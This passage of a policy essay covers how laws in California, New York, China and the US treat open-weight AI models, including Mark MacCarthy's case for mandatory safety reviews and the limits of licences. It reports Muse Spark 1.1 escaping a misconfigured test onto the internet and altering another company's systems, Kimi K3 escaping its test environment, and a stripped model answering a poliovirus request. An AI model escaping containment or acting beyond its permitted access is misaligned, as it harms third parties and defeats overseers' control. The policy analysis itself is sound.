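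The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers can exclude the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A rival's open-weight model doesn't qualify. A developer could still argue that its model wouldn't contribute materially to a disaster, but the exclusion does little to support the comparisons that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made.

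Compute thresholds can miss models that deserve testing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU hours. If each GPU averaged 400 trillion calculations a second, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a third of the European threshold and 3% of California's. Other work that counts towards the total, such as generating private training data, would raise this estimate. Even so, probably neither threshold would have required the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on the model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier could become dangerous and might need further legislation.

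New York has passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### China's rules for services

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour. Because the measures regulate services, a company that hosts a chatbot for the public probably has more obligations under them than one that only uploads weights, even if the uploaded model is more dangerous.

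China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, deals more directly with advanced models. The Indian Express reports that the framework's list of risks includes models that bypass safety controls or obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation. But if SemiAnalysis is right that no Chinese rule ties duties to a model's capability, developers have no duty to test for cyber or biological dangers, whether or not they publish weights. DeepSeek's December policy would then go further than Chinese law requires.

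### The federal review and MacCarthy's argument

The US government has a voluntary safety review for new AI models but has revealed little about it. In August 2026, Mark MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. He attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese models. The exclusion may have ended since then, or may have been narrower than it appeared.

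MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaigners that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea. But he thinks open models should still have to meet safety requirements. People who use a model in ordinary ways face foreseeable risks whether it is open or closed, so its developer should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Publishing the weights is a "separate business decision" that shouldn't affect this duty. He wants the government to include open models in its review, and Congress to make such reviews permanent and mandatory.

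One of MacCarthy's examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, the model got onto the internet because the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured its setup. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why publishing them should exempt the new version from the same rigorous testing. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

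These examples support his argument well. An AI agent can exceed its instructions on a customer's computers as easily as on the developer's. Exempting open models also removes an outside check just before the company publishes the weights, which it can't undo. The exemption could even encourage a company to publish weights to avoid a review, though the lost revenue would probably deter most companies from doing this with a valuable flagship model.

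MacCarthy considers two objections. The first is that safety requirements for open models are pointless because people can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI demonstrated the danger with a Chinese model whose safeguards someone had removed. He told it he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a host can still step in when customers misuse fine-tuning, and distillation produces a different model without changing the original. But his conclusion still holds, because many people never try to remove a model's safeguards and benefit from having them, and because a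 review can include worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The second objection is that a review does little unless the government can ban models that fail it, and a ban on published weights can't work. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that copies of the weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad kept downloading them.

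MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws. Most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary businesses wouldn't want it. He accepts that the law can't easily reach users and servers abroad, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on narrow shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require any model sold in the US, open or closed, to pass the safety requirements, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

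How well a ban would work depends on the model and the danger. Pressure on cloud companies could greatly reduce the use of a model too large for most people's own computers, but not of one that runs on a laptop. A ban would also do more against careless businesses than against someone planning a biological attack, who needs only one copy. This is a good reason to review models before their weights are public, when the government can still prevent the first download. Reviewing Chinese models before release would require China's cooperation or the developer's consent.

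Amodei had called for similar mandatory testing in July, and the EU already requires it for models with systemic risk.

### What licences can enforce

A developer can also try to control published weights through their licence. The EU's Code mentions changing a licence or restricting use as ways to limit a model's availability when its risks are too high. California requires frontier developers to state any general restrictions on use.

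Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes. A developer won't notice most violations on private copies, and may have no practical way to sue a foreign army or an anonymous criminal when it does. Someone prepared to commit a serious crime is also unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

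Licences work better against companies that operate openly and want to stay in business. If a cloud provider sells access to Kimi K3, Moonshot can see the advertised service and demand its share of the revenue. Moonshot can't do much about someone who uses a private copy to write malware.
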